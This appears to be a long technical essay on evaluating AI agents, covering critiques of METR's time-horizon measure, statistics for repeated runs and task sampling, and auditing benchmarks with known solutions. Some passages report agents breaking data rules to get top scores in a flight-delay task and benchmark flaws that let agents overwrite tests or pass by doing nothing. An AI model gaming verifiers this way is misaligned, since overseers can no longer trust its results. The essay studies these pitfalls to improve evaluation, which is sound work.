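If every human time in the suite were twice the true value, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error confined to the long tasks would distort the trend more, because it affects only the strongest models. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the long tasks really took half as long as METR assumes, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon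 of about six hours, and the doubling time would be 5.4 months. The trend over several years would therefore change little, even though the absolute horizon had been overstated by a factor of two. Such errors could distort a comparison between two recent models much more if the models differ mainly on tasks with estimated times.

Witkin also objects to how METR paid the engineers. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slower work, but METR also paid bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all participants spent on it, and the fastest received an additional bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus for being fastest is $320. Someone with a one-in-four chance of winning it can expect $80 from it, the same as the pay for one more hour of work. The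 two incentives seem to roughly cancel out for an average participant, while someone who expects to be slow has little reason to hurry. The pay scheme could lengthen the human times somewhat, but it is hard to see how it could produce a trend in which models improve a hundredfold on the same tasks.

Proper baselines for longer tasks would be expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate. Twenty such tasks with four attempts each would cost at least $640,000, and METR would also have to find enough experienced programmers willing to spend a month on a single task.

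### Witkin's other objections

Witkin's main complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. He quotes METR's own list of the differences:

- a program can score every task automatically;
- no task involves other autonomous agents;
- few tasks require economical use of a limited resource;
- few tasks punish a single mistake;
- the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

METR also rated each task that takes a minute or more for 16 kinds of "messiness". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

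It is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job. The 30% figure is out of date as evidence of what current agents can do, because the models came from 2025 or earlier. It would also help to know whether the messier tasks were longer, since length would then explain part of the gap.

Witkin also raises contamination. About 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions, and for another 10 the tasks themselves were public. This seems a more serious threat to the trend than the pay, because biased human times are the same for every model, while a newer model may have memorised more of the solutions than an older one. Contamination could therefore make progress look faster than it was. It would also hide the failures that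 long tasks are supposed to reveal, because an agent that remembers the solution doesn't need to keep track of what it found out along the way.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addresses the narrow choice of tasks by applying a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It describes the individual results as noisy but finds a similar overall trend. Witkin replies in *Transformer* that many of the other benchmarks rely on guesses of how long humans take and on equally artificial tasks, and that AI companies train their models for all of them. Measures that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. But his conclusion that we learn almost nothing of substance from METR's benchmark is too strong. The time humans take does predict which of METR's software tasks agents fail, which would be hard to explain if the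 times were meaningless.

### Replacing the straight line

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve *f*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The function *f* can be nonlinear but never decreases, and both *f* and β are the same for all agents. A more elaborate version uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. Each task's difficulty is made up of the value *f* predicts from its human time, a part shared with related tasks, and a part specific to that task.

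The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models on task families left out of the fitting. Both models predicted success better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures, with the largest gains for AI models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates for those AI models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. A bootstrap redraws the tasks but still assumes a straight line, so its intervals don't include the error from that assumption.

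In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they plotted their ability scores (α) on a suitable scale, the points almost coincided with METR's. They suggest that METR may have been measuring a general ability all along and converting it to hours on a slightly distorted scale. They assume that the tasks are representative and that human time means the same thing for every task, so their results don't answer Witkin's criticism.

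METR had partly anticipated the criticism. It wrote in its January note that a flexible curve that can't increase with task length would be better, but that it had wanted a method that was easy to understand. Its researchers had also tried such curves, but they fitted a separate one for each model, and these predicted no better than the straight line. The predictions seem to have improved because all models shared one curve.

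The modelling choices matter most at the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR explains that results depend more on the analysis as models saturate the suite. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The line also isn't guaranteed to stay straight beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, which would make an extrapolated horizon of 71 or 270 hours even less meaningful.

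### The update of November 2026

METR had known for some time that it needed longer tasks. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

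The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the results: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and a single figure without its confidence interval is little help in judging whether the new tasks range far enough above and below Astra's ability to measure it.

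Longer tasks extend the range of horizons the suite can measure, but estimating their completion times makes the human baselines uncertain again. If METR overestimates how long people would need for the new tasks, it will overestimate the horizons of the models that the old suite could not measure. More hard tasks would narrow the interval around the crossing point, even if nobody knew how many hours that point represents. Timing people on a few of the new tasks would help convert it to hours.

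METR also added open-ended work from AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that the time horizon depends heavily on whether a program can check the answer. They are not evidence of long-horizon failures, since a model with poor judgment would do badly at choosing an evaluation even if the choice took five minutes.

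### OpenAI's measurements of its own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports agents' success rates on real tasks from OpenAI researchers, grouped by OpenAI's estimate of the time a human would need. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are far below what a time horizon of a working week would suggest.

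These figures are success rates for two ranges of task length, whereas a horizon is the task length at a fixed success rate. We can roughly convert them to a horizon by placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through both points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
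| Implied 50% crossing | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| Implied 80% crossing | 13 min | 16 min |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80% values are extrapolated far below the measured range, so they could easily be wrong. They do show how much the choice of threshold matters. The 50% crossing rose by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% crossing by a factor of 1.3, so someone could use the same data to argue that progress is fast or that it is slow.

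In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and estimates that agents at OpenAI complete tasks about 16 minutes long with 80% success. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Projections based on METR's horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

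Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of hours, since OpenAI's tasks come from people who work on its systems every day, while METR times newcomers. Naam mentions an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times as fast. If that applied fully, a 33-fold or 41-fold gap would shrink to about threefold or fourfold. His METR figure is also projected from a general index of model ability, not measured. The rest of the gap probably reflects the messiness of real work, as Witkin would expect.

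The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running models in production. If researchers delegate more monitoring in one month than in another, the average changes even if the agents don't. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem but eventually becomes too easy.

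### What a horizon can show about context loss and drift

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, which fits this description, but compounding errors or harder steps would produce the same pattern.

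The shape of the curve might suggest whether agents fail long tasks because errors compound or because the agents deteriorate during long runs. Suppose an agent has the same risk of a fatal error in every hour of human-equivalent work and succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks. It would then succeed on 80% of 3.9-hour tasks and 18% of 30-hour tasks. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 also crosses 50% at 12 hours, but it drops to 80% at just 70 minutes and is still at 37% at 30 hours. This decline is more gradual than compounding alone would predict, whereas deterioration during long runs should make it steeper.

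This is not good evidence that Opus 4.6 avoids long-horizon failures. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard ones flattens the curve, which could easily hide real deterioration.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether repeated attempts by the same model at the same task all had the same outcome. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be unanimous, but 83% were. An agent with a 50% success rate at some length therefore seems to solve some tasks of that length nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. Random slips that build up over a run would produce more mixed results, so most failures in the suite probably have a cause specific to the task, such as a step the agent can't do. The cause could also be a fact the agent loses track of in every run, since the same task can trigger the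 same lapse each time.

The suite was also not built to provoke drift. Few of its tasks have changing environments, none involve other agents, and a single mistake rarely makes the whole task fail, so little in them would pull an agent away from its goal or make a temporary departure harmful. A task that takes a person a long time doesn't necessarily test memory either, because human time is not the same as dependency depth. A 16-hour task may fit comfortably into an agent's context window if a person would spend most of those hours reading documentation or waiting for a program to finish.

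METR's data could still help find long-horizon failures, because item-response theory separates a task's difficulty from the difficulty its human time predicts. A researcher could record each task's dependency depth and how much history agents typically accumulate before they need an early result. If tasks with long chains of dependent stages were harder than other tasks with the same human time, and especially if this held only for agents whose scaffold had compacted the history, context loss would be a plausible explanation. The researcher would also need to measure the difficulty of the individual steps independently, to rule out the simpler explanation that the chains contain harder work. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 long tasks, most of them with estimated times, so it is probably too small for this analysis at the lengths where it would matter most.

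## Repeated runs: how many tasks and attempts a comparison needs

How many long tasks a test needs depends on two sources of random variation in its scores. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different selection of tasks would have produced a different score. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the first source of variation.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a small example of how misleading a single attempt can be. With one attempt at each of five coding tasks, one agent configuration led another by 0.054. Its 0.300 lead on one task accounted for more than the whole difference. When Jarmak ran both configurations three times on each task, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the lead on that one task disappeared. It had come from one unusually bad attempt by the trailing configuration.

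### Variation between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. Below, a round means one attempt at each of the 500 tasks.

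The best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between rounds ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If each agent is run for only one round, a reported improvement of two or three points could therefore easily be noise.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model deterministic, but runs still varied because rounding and the way servers group requests differ from run to run. In two attempts at the same task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

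Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more between runs on longer tasks, because an early difference has more time to affect later steps. This is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Their scaffolds also kept the whole history, so the results don't include any variation that compaction might add.

They use the standard deviation σ to calculate how many rounds each agent needs. To detect a true difference of Δ,

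*n* ≥ 2 × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equal agents, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a statistical power of 80%. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of rounds needed. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Nine rounds of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts per agent. A test with 20 long tasks would need about 221 rounds to detect the same 2-point difference, because each round averages over far fewer attempts. This assumes the outcomes on each task vary equally. Few testers could run that many rounds of tasks that take hours.

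*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied variation on a single task in more depth. An agent receives a working program that predicts flight delays and tries to improve it. The score is the probability that the improved program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. Six combinations of agent software and model each did the task 52 times.

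Among the runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. If a tester had compared two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers may be optimistic, because they are based on the largest differences in the data, which chance tends to exaggerate.

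### The choice of tasks

The estimate of nine rounds covers only repeated attempts at the same 500 tasks. A tester can use it to decide how many rounds are enough to show that one agent is better on those bug reports, but not to conclude that the agent would also be better on 500 other bug reports of the same kind. METR's intervals for time horizons cover both kinds of uncertainty, because its bootstrap resamples tasks as well as runs.

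Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If a test has *n* randomly chosen tasks and the agent attempts each one *K* times, the variance of its average score is

Var = (*V*ₜ + *V*ₐ / *K*) / *n*

*V*ₜ measures how much the agent's true success rate varies from task to task, and *V*ₐ measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. Raising *K* shrinks only the second term.

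One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample, the standard error of one round is 2.1 points. About half of the variance in a round's score comes from the attempts and half from the choice of tasks. Averaging nine rounds would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, but even unlimited rounds would leave it at 1.5.

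With a fixed total of *N* attempts, the variance is (*KV*ₜ + *V*ₐ) / *N*. This is lowest when *K* is 1, so new tasks are always better than repeats. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *V*ₜ is 1/12 and *V*ₐ is 1/6. With these values, 300 attempts give the following precision.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
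| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5.8 points |

Someone usually has to write and check each new long task, and perhaps time a person on it, so a tester with only 30 good tasks may have to repeat them.

Some repeats are also necessary to measure how much results vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score and the other 3,520 runs add nothing. But a tester can't know that after only one run per task. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes running every task a few times first, then using most of the remaining runs on tasks whose outcomes varied. Ideally, the number of runs is proportional to the standard deviation of a task's outcomes, so a task that the agent solves half the time gets about 3.6 times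 as many runs as one it solves 98% of the time.

### Pairing and clustering

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester should compare them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both agents, and taking the difference between their scores on each task removes this shared difficulty from the comparison.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks once each. Both solve 45 of them, only the first agent solves another 15, only the second solves another 5, and neither solves the other 35. The first agent leads 60% to 50%. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points and the 95% interval runs from −3.7 to 23.7, so the agents might be equal. If the tester uses the pairing, only the 20 tasks on which the agents' results differ add to the uncertainty. The standard error falls to 4.4 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5, which excludes zero.

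The two agents' results in this example have a correlation of 0.61. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests, so the benefit of pairing is often considerable, and it requires no extra runs. Pairing doesn't reduce the nine rounds, because that calculation already holds the tasks fixed and the remaining variation between attempts is independent for the two agents.

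Related results need the opposite correction. Miller calculated that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, roughly triples when the calculation accounts for this grouping. Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. If an agent always solves 10 of 20 tasks and never solves the other 10, ten attempts at each produce 200 results. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points, but the true value for this kind of task is about 11. The tester can avoid this mistake by first averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. When several bugs belong to one chain, or several questions concern one dialogue, the tester can average over the whole chain or dialogue in the same way.

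### Succeeding every time, and failures nobody has seen

An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. If one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and another has an even chance on every task, both average 50%. But pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, is 50% for the first agent and 12.5% for the second when *k* is three.

To estimate pass^k from *m* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded, the tester calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

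pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If a task has 7 successes in 10 attempts, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 for that task is 29%. The tester then averages pass^3 over all tasks.

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average and 15.5% of them in all five attempts. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved only 0.5% of them all five times. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts was 52.9%, compared with the 88% expected if all tasks were equally hard. The agent evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, as METR's repeated runs also showed.

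Each attempt at a task starts with an empty context, so nothing from the first attempt can confuse the agent in the fifth. Five attempts are therefore not equivalent to one task five times as long. Pass^k can show that an agent is unreliable, but not that its reliability falls during a run.

Safety tests often look for failures that are rare or that nobody has yet observed. If an agent fails with probability *q* in each independent run, the probability of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

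*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent completes 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, so an agent that breaks a rule in nearly one run in ten could still pass the test. Excluding a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 clean runs. A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

In the investment test described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs. If those runs were independent, they rule out an average failure rate above about 1.2% under the conditions tested, but not for runs of several thousand steps.

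### What longer tasks add to a comparison

As with the running total, longer tasks can magnify a small difference between agents. Suppose one agent gets each step right with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.9995, and a task succeeds only if every step does. With success rates *P*₁ and *P*₂, the number of runs each agent needs for 80% power is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (*P*₁(1 − *P*₁) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)) / (*P*₁ − *P*₂)²

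The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the same two values as before.

| Steps per run | Weaker agent succeeds | Stronger agent succeeds | Runs per agent | Steps per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 95.1% | 483 | 48,000 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 60.6% | 65 | 65,000 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 36.8% | 51 | 102,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 114 | 570,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 1,200 | 12 million |

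At 10 steps, both agents almost always succeed, so their success rates barely differ. At 10,000 steps, both almost always fail, and the weaker agent would probably not succeed even once in 1,200 runs. The comparison needs the fewest runs at around 2,000 steps.

Lengthening tasks from 10 steps to 1,000 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of more than 70 but raises the total number of steps from 47,000 to 65,000. If the tester can stop each run at its first error, the total barely changes with task length. As long as the error rate per step is constant, a long task is equivalent to a series of short ones, so short tasks work equally well for the comparison.

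Long tasks are necessary when the error rate changes during a run. Suppose two agents both get 99.95% of steps right for the first 500 steps. One then continues at the same rate, while the other drops to 99.8%, perhaps because its scaffold starts compacting the history. No number of 500-step runs can distinguish them. At 1,000 steps, their success rates are 61% and 29%, and 34 runs of each agent are enough to detect the difference.

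### A study of 23,392 runs

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) combined repeated runs with tasks of different lengths. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups of 99 by the time they estimated a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds. The results include 23,392 of the 23,760 planned runs.

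In the basic scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on tasks longer than 2 hours. All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls as tasks get longer, and that using short tests to choose models for long tasks leads to the wrong choices.

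The clearest change in ranking was between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B. They were almost equal on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but Llama led by 54.5% to 34.3% on the longest. With 99 tasks, this 20-point gap is much larger than chance would readily explain, but it may be due more to the kinds of task than to their length. On the two longer groups combined, the models were nearly tied in software engineering, at about 12%, and Llama's biggest lead was in web research, at 68% to 27%.

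Another reversal in the study is doubtful. Khanal and colleagues describe GLM-4.5 Air as the best model on short tasks, with 94.9%, and only the fourth best on the longest. Every rate in the table they use is a whole number of tasks out of 99, which is very unlikely for averages of three attempts, so the table seems to include only one result per task. In a second table of the same success rates, GLM scores 91% on the shortest tasks and ranks fourth on both the shortest and the longest.

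### Were the longer tasks also harder?

The design did not match difficulty across durations. The groups contain different tasks, from fixing a bug in one function to converting a whole program from Python 2 to Python 3.

The study's results suggest that difficulty plays a large part. The share of GLM's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. These runs had little time to accumulate errors, so a harder start seems at least as likely an explanation as the one Khanal and colleagues give, which is that one error leads to another.

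Human time was also a poor guide to the length of the agent's work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. Average partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than error compounding predicts. They treat a task in the 30-minute to 2-hour group as four short tasks in a row, which gives Qwen3 30B an expected success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, compared with an observed 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. The factor of four is also arbitrary. A factor based on how long the tasks take humans would be much larger, which would lower every prediction.

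Their measure of how much duration "amplifies" variance needs similar caution. It divides the variance of results on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. For pass-or-fail results, that variance depends largely on the success rate *p*, through *p*(1 − *p*). Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of shorter tasks and 48.8% of longer ones, which gives a ratio of 1.26, the same as the published value. The best models have high ratios mostly because they scored over 90% on the shorter tasks, where there was little variance, so the ratios are not evidence that these models behave more erratically in long runs.

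Fixed limits may also have lowered the scores on long tasks. A run ended after 70 steps (or 50, according to another passage) or 120,000 input tokens. If the token limit counts the history again each time the scaffold sends it, a run that adds 500 tokens per step would reach the limit after about 21 steps. The longest tasks were estimated to need up to 60 steps.

This matters for the study's claim that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" on long tasks. The second scaffold let the agent write notes and inserted all of them into the prompt at every turn. No model's partial-credit score improved with this scaffold on the two longer groups of tasks. Khanal and colleagues class six models as worse and four as unaffected, although three models with the same published drop of 0.03 are split between the two classes. Kimi K2.5 and Mistral 24B clearly did worse, with drops of 0.14 and 0.13.

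The results are good evidence against adding this notebook under these limits, since writing and re-reading notes used up steps and tokens, but they hardly show that memory is harmful in general. Each run had so little text that the history probably fit in most models' context windows, so the notes had little lost information to replace, as on LoCoMo.

### Few long tasks or many short ones

A tester looking for late failures on a fixed budget needs both short and long tasks. Suppose an agent's per-step accuracy drops from 99.95% to 99.8% after step 500, and the tester has a budget of 100,000 steps. Spending it all on 500-step runs would miss the drop, because those runs end before it happens. With only 1,000-step runs, the agent would succeed 29% of the time, but so would an agent with a constant per-step accuracy of 99.875%, so the tester couldn't detect the drop from the success rate alone.

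The budget is split evenly between 100 short runs and 50 runs twice as long. The short runs succeed about 78% of the time, which predicts a success rate of 0.78², or 61%, for the long runs, but they succeed 29% of the time. This design detects the gap with a power of more than 90%. It works because its uncertainty, like that of the horizon residual, depends heavily on the number of full runs. The design relies on the second half of the task being no harder than the first, which the tester has to check separately.

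However, the same number of steps usually costs more in one long task than in several short ones, because later steps have a longer history to process, even if caching reduces the difference. Tests of long interactive tasks are therefore often small. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and then revise them twice. Across 27 such series, average scores on games not used for the revisions rose by 2.8 points out of 100, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 7.4. The design could reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more. When they ran one unchanged scaffold ten times on the same twenty games, its score had a standard deviation of 4.0, so two runs could easily differ by five points or more.

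Running only some of a benchmark's tasks saves money, but the share needed varies widely between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results task by task to see when a partial run would lead to the same choice between two agents as the full benchmark. Huang allowed up to 5% wrong decisions in each direction and up to 25% undecided comparisons. On AppWorld, where agents operate apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. The customer-service test τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

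These percentages apply to reproducing a known result on fixed tasks and do not show how agents would rank on new ones. Huang also required every group of tasks, such as each code repository, to appear in the subset. A test for long-horizon failures should also group tasks by length, because a tester who runs the cheapest tasks first and stops when one agent is ahead will mostly leave out the long ones.

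### Partial credit

Partial credit can provide more information from each long run. Suppose a task has five independent subtasks, and two agents complete each one with probabilities of 50% and 60%. They complete the whole task 3.1% and 7.8% of the time, so telling them apart takes about 370 runs each if only full successes count. If each completed subtask earns a fifth of a point, it takes 77 runs each. The advantage shrinks if the subtasks tend to succeed or fail together, because each result then adds less new information.

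The score can reward the wrong part of the run. Khanal and colleagues arrange subtasks from simplest to hardest and give each one a weight. In a task to speed up a slow database query, finding the cause earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and changes nothing could plausibly earn 0.45, because the data would still be intact. The problem is worse for long-horizon failures, which tend to affect the last subtasks. If a task has ten equally weighted stages, an agent that fails only the last one because it forgot a constraint gets 0.9, and so does an agent that fails only an easy first stage. Reporting the success rate of each stage distinguishes the two cases.

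A finer score can also give the highest marks to runs that broke the rules. In the flight-delay task, 10 of the 312 repeated runs broke the rules about data, for example by training on records meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores came from these ten runs. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the gap between the average results of the six combinations. Checking whether runs followed the rules, separately from the score, would matter most to someone who runs an agent several times and keeps the best result.

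## Checking the test itself with agents and solutions whose result is known

Repeated runs reduce random variation, but they can't correct a verifier that gives the same wrong result every time. To find such faults, a tester can run cases whose correct result is known. A correct solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. For long tasks, the tester also needs to compare an agent with a control copy that has a deliberate memory defect. If the defective copy doesn't score lower, the test can't detect that defect.

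### Correct, empty and nearly correct solutions

When a correct solution fails, either the task is broken or the verifier is too strict. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a study of context compaction, examined 44 failed runs. Nine of them, about a fifth, came from a scenario that no method solved because its reference solution contradicted the data in the environment. Those nine failures were therefore not evidence about compaction. Running the reference solution first would probably have exposed the fault.

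*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test, replayed reference runs, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand, and corrected 101 of them. A person also completed some of the tasks that the tested models had failed in every trial, so those tasks were at least possible.

A verifier should be tested on more than one correct solution, because it might accept only the reference solution and reject other valid ones. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), a verifier rejected valid solutions because they used a harmless read-only query that was missing from its list of permitted tool calls. Each of the benchmark's 222 tasks therefore comes with several solutions, which must reveal whether a verifier accepts everything, rejects everything, or accepts only the reference.

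Running a test on an empty solution reveals only crude faults in the test. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also used near misses, which are solutions that are almost correct. For customer-service tasks, they took an agent's run and removed its last change to the database. For coding tasks, they removed one added line from the correct patch. They also deleted a check from the verifier and required the verdict on at least one solution to change. If no verdict changes, none of the solutions tests that check.

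### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known problems from 17 agent benchmarks into a checklist and applied it to ten of them. They found that seven had problems with task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability it is meant to test. Seven had problems with outcome validity, which means that a passing verdict shows real success. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

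A well-known example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a company's rules. The verifier compares the final database with the expected one and sometimes checks the agent's replies for required text. Some requests break the rules, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. For these requests, the expected database is the same as the original, so two useless agents score surprisingly well.

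| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints all the data it can reach | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only 30% for GPT-5, 20% for o3 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 therefore passed 15 of the 50 tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 19, so GPT-5 must have failed at least four of those 19, presumably because it made a change it should have refused.

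This fault can hide a memory failure. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the 31 airline tasks that need an action or a particular answer, and on 60% of the other 19, where stopping counts as a correct refusal. A defective copy forgets the request in half of its runs and stops. Its success rate falls to 30% on the first group but rises to 80% on the second, so the total falls only from 60% to 49%. Reporting the two groups separately would show the 30-point loss.

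Zhu and colleagues found quite different faults in other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests inside a password-protected archive | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Random test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
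| WebArena (website tasks) | The verifier ignored irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepted some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | The verifier looked for a delay command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |

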